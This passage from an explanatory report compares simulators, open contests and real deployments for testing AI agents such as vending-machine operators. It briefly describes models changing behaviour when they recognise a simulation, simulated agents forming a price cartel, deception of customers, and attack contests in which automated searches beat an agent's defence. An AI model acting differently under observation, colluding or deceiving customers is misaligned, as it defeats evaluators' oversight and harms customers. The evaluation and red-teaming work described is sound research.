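| Open competition between entries | Crashes, timing faults, missing fallbacks | Mass first-day orders, hotel-price spikes | Faulty price formula, unlimited entries per team |

Open competitions have the clearest advantage in the last column, as the supply-chain games showed. In an internal simulation, the people who wrote the rules usually also write the agents or their instructions, and there is no prize for proving them wrong.

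Internal simulations are better than competitions for separating the causes of a failure. Anthropic could remove a messaging channel, replace a group with a single agent or swap one model for another while keeping everything else the same. Competition organisers can make such changes afterwards if they have the entries' code, but during the event the entrants decide what changes.

### Do findings in a simulator carry over to real use?

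Whether a failure carries over from a test to a real system depends on the kind of failure. A defect in an agent carries over most easily, because the developer may deploy the same program that failed the test. A flaw in the rules carries over only if the real system has the same rule. For example, few real suppliers sell at half price just because nobody has ordered yet. An interaction failure depends on the other agents and on what each has to gain, so a cartel among three simulated vending machines is weak evidence of how often cartels will form among real shops.

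Unlike a hand-written trading agent, a language model may recognise that it is in a simulation. In a talk described by the conference series AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, who created the original vending benchmark, pointed to reports from Anthropic that a model's behaviour changes when this happens. An evaluator then cannot tell whether a model that cheats a simulated customer would also cheat a real one. Evaluators also cannot simply adjust their results up or down, since a model may collude more freely when nobody can be hurt, or behave better because it is probably under observation.

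Andon Labs responded by giving agents real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm, radio stations and vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by six models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs monitors the machines for how well the agents do the job and for misbehaviour such as deceiving customers.

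Real use has exposed failures that simulations left out. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal let a Claude agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices with $1,000 to start. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon in financial ruin. Two months later, the newer Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a simulated year. Because the models differed, the two results do not show how much the setting mattered, but making money in a simulation does not guarantee that an agent can run a real business well.

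So far, simulations have often been based on problems first seen in real use. After running real machines, Andon Labs updated its benchmark to include dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and suppliers that go bankrupt. Anthropic's experiment with the three conflicting agents also began with something its researchers had seen in deployment. These cases are good evidence that simulators can reproduce real failures, but weaker evidence that a failure first seen in a simulator will later occur outside it, which is what a developer needs to know before release.

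Contests can also take place in the real economy. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. A service called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and one selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. The setting is realistic, but these are too few sales to tell whether an agent is poor or was unlucky, and nobody can rerun the same market to check.

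### Cost, speed, secrecy and repetition

A simulated year in the vending benchmark costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra. Six runs with Astra cost about $4,900. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid its seven highest scorers a total of $14,600, on top of smaller prizes for each challenge, and Gray Swan's 2025 challenge offered far more. Prizes pay for only part of the work, because most participants win nothing. Contests are therefore a cheap source of labour for organisers, but an unreliable one. MOASEI received only one entry in 2026.

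Internal tests are usually faster. Anthropic can run its four-hour episodes in parallel and repeat them whenever it trains a new model. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge lasted four weeks, and the supply-chain organisers could test revised rules with a full field of competitors only once a year. In the 2025 challenge, people needed fewer attempts than a program to find a successful attack, but they write each attempt more slowly.

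A developer can also test an unreleased model in private and fix what it finds before anyone else can exploit it. But the developer decides what to publish. Anthropic reported unflattering results about its own models, but outsiders cannot tell how complete those results are. An open contest gives outsiders some of the evidence, and organisers can still keep part of the system hidden. The researchers who ran the 2025 contest nevertheless recommend that developers tell attackers about every defence, because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail once someone discovers how it works. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, their automated search beat one defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information.

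A single run of any of these methods can mislead. Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that even the best models sometimes misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or drifted into behaviour unrelated to the business, and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when a model's working memory filled up, so a full memory was not a reliable warning sign. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranking lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± 2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± 1,181, and the $245 gap is far too small to show which is better.

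Researchers using a simulator can collect more data by running it more times. Organisers can also rerun the entries from a finished competition if they have kept the code. They cannot repeat an attack contest under the same conditions, because participants who have already broken an agent know how to do it again, and a new group would have different skills. They can easily replay the attacks, but these become less informative as developers train new models to resist them.
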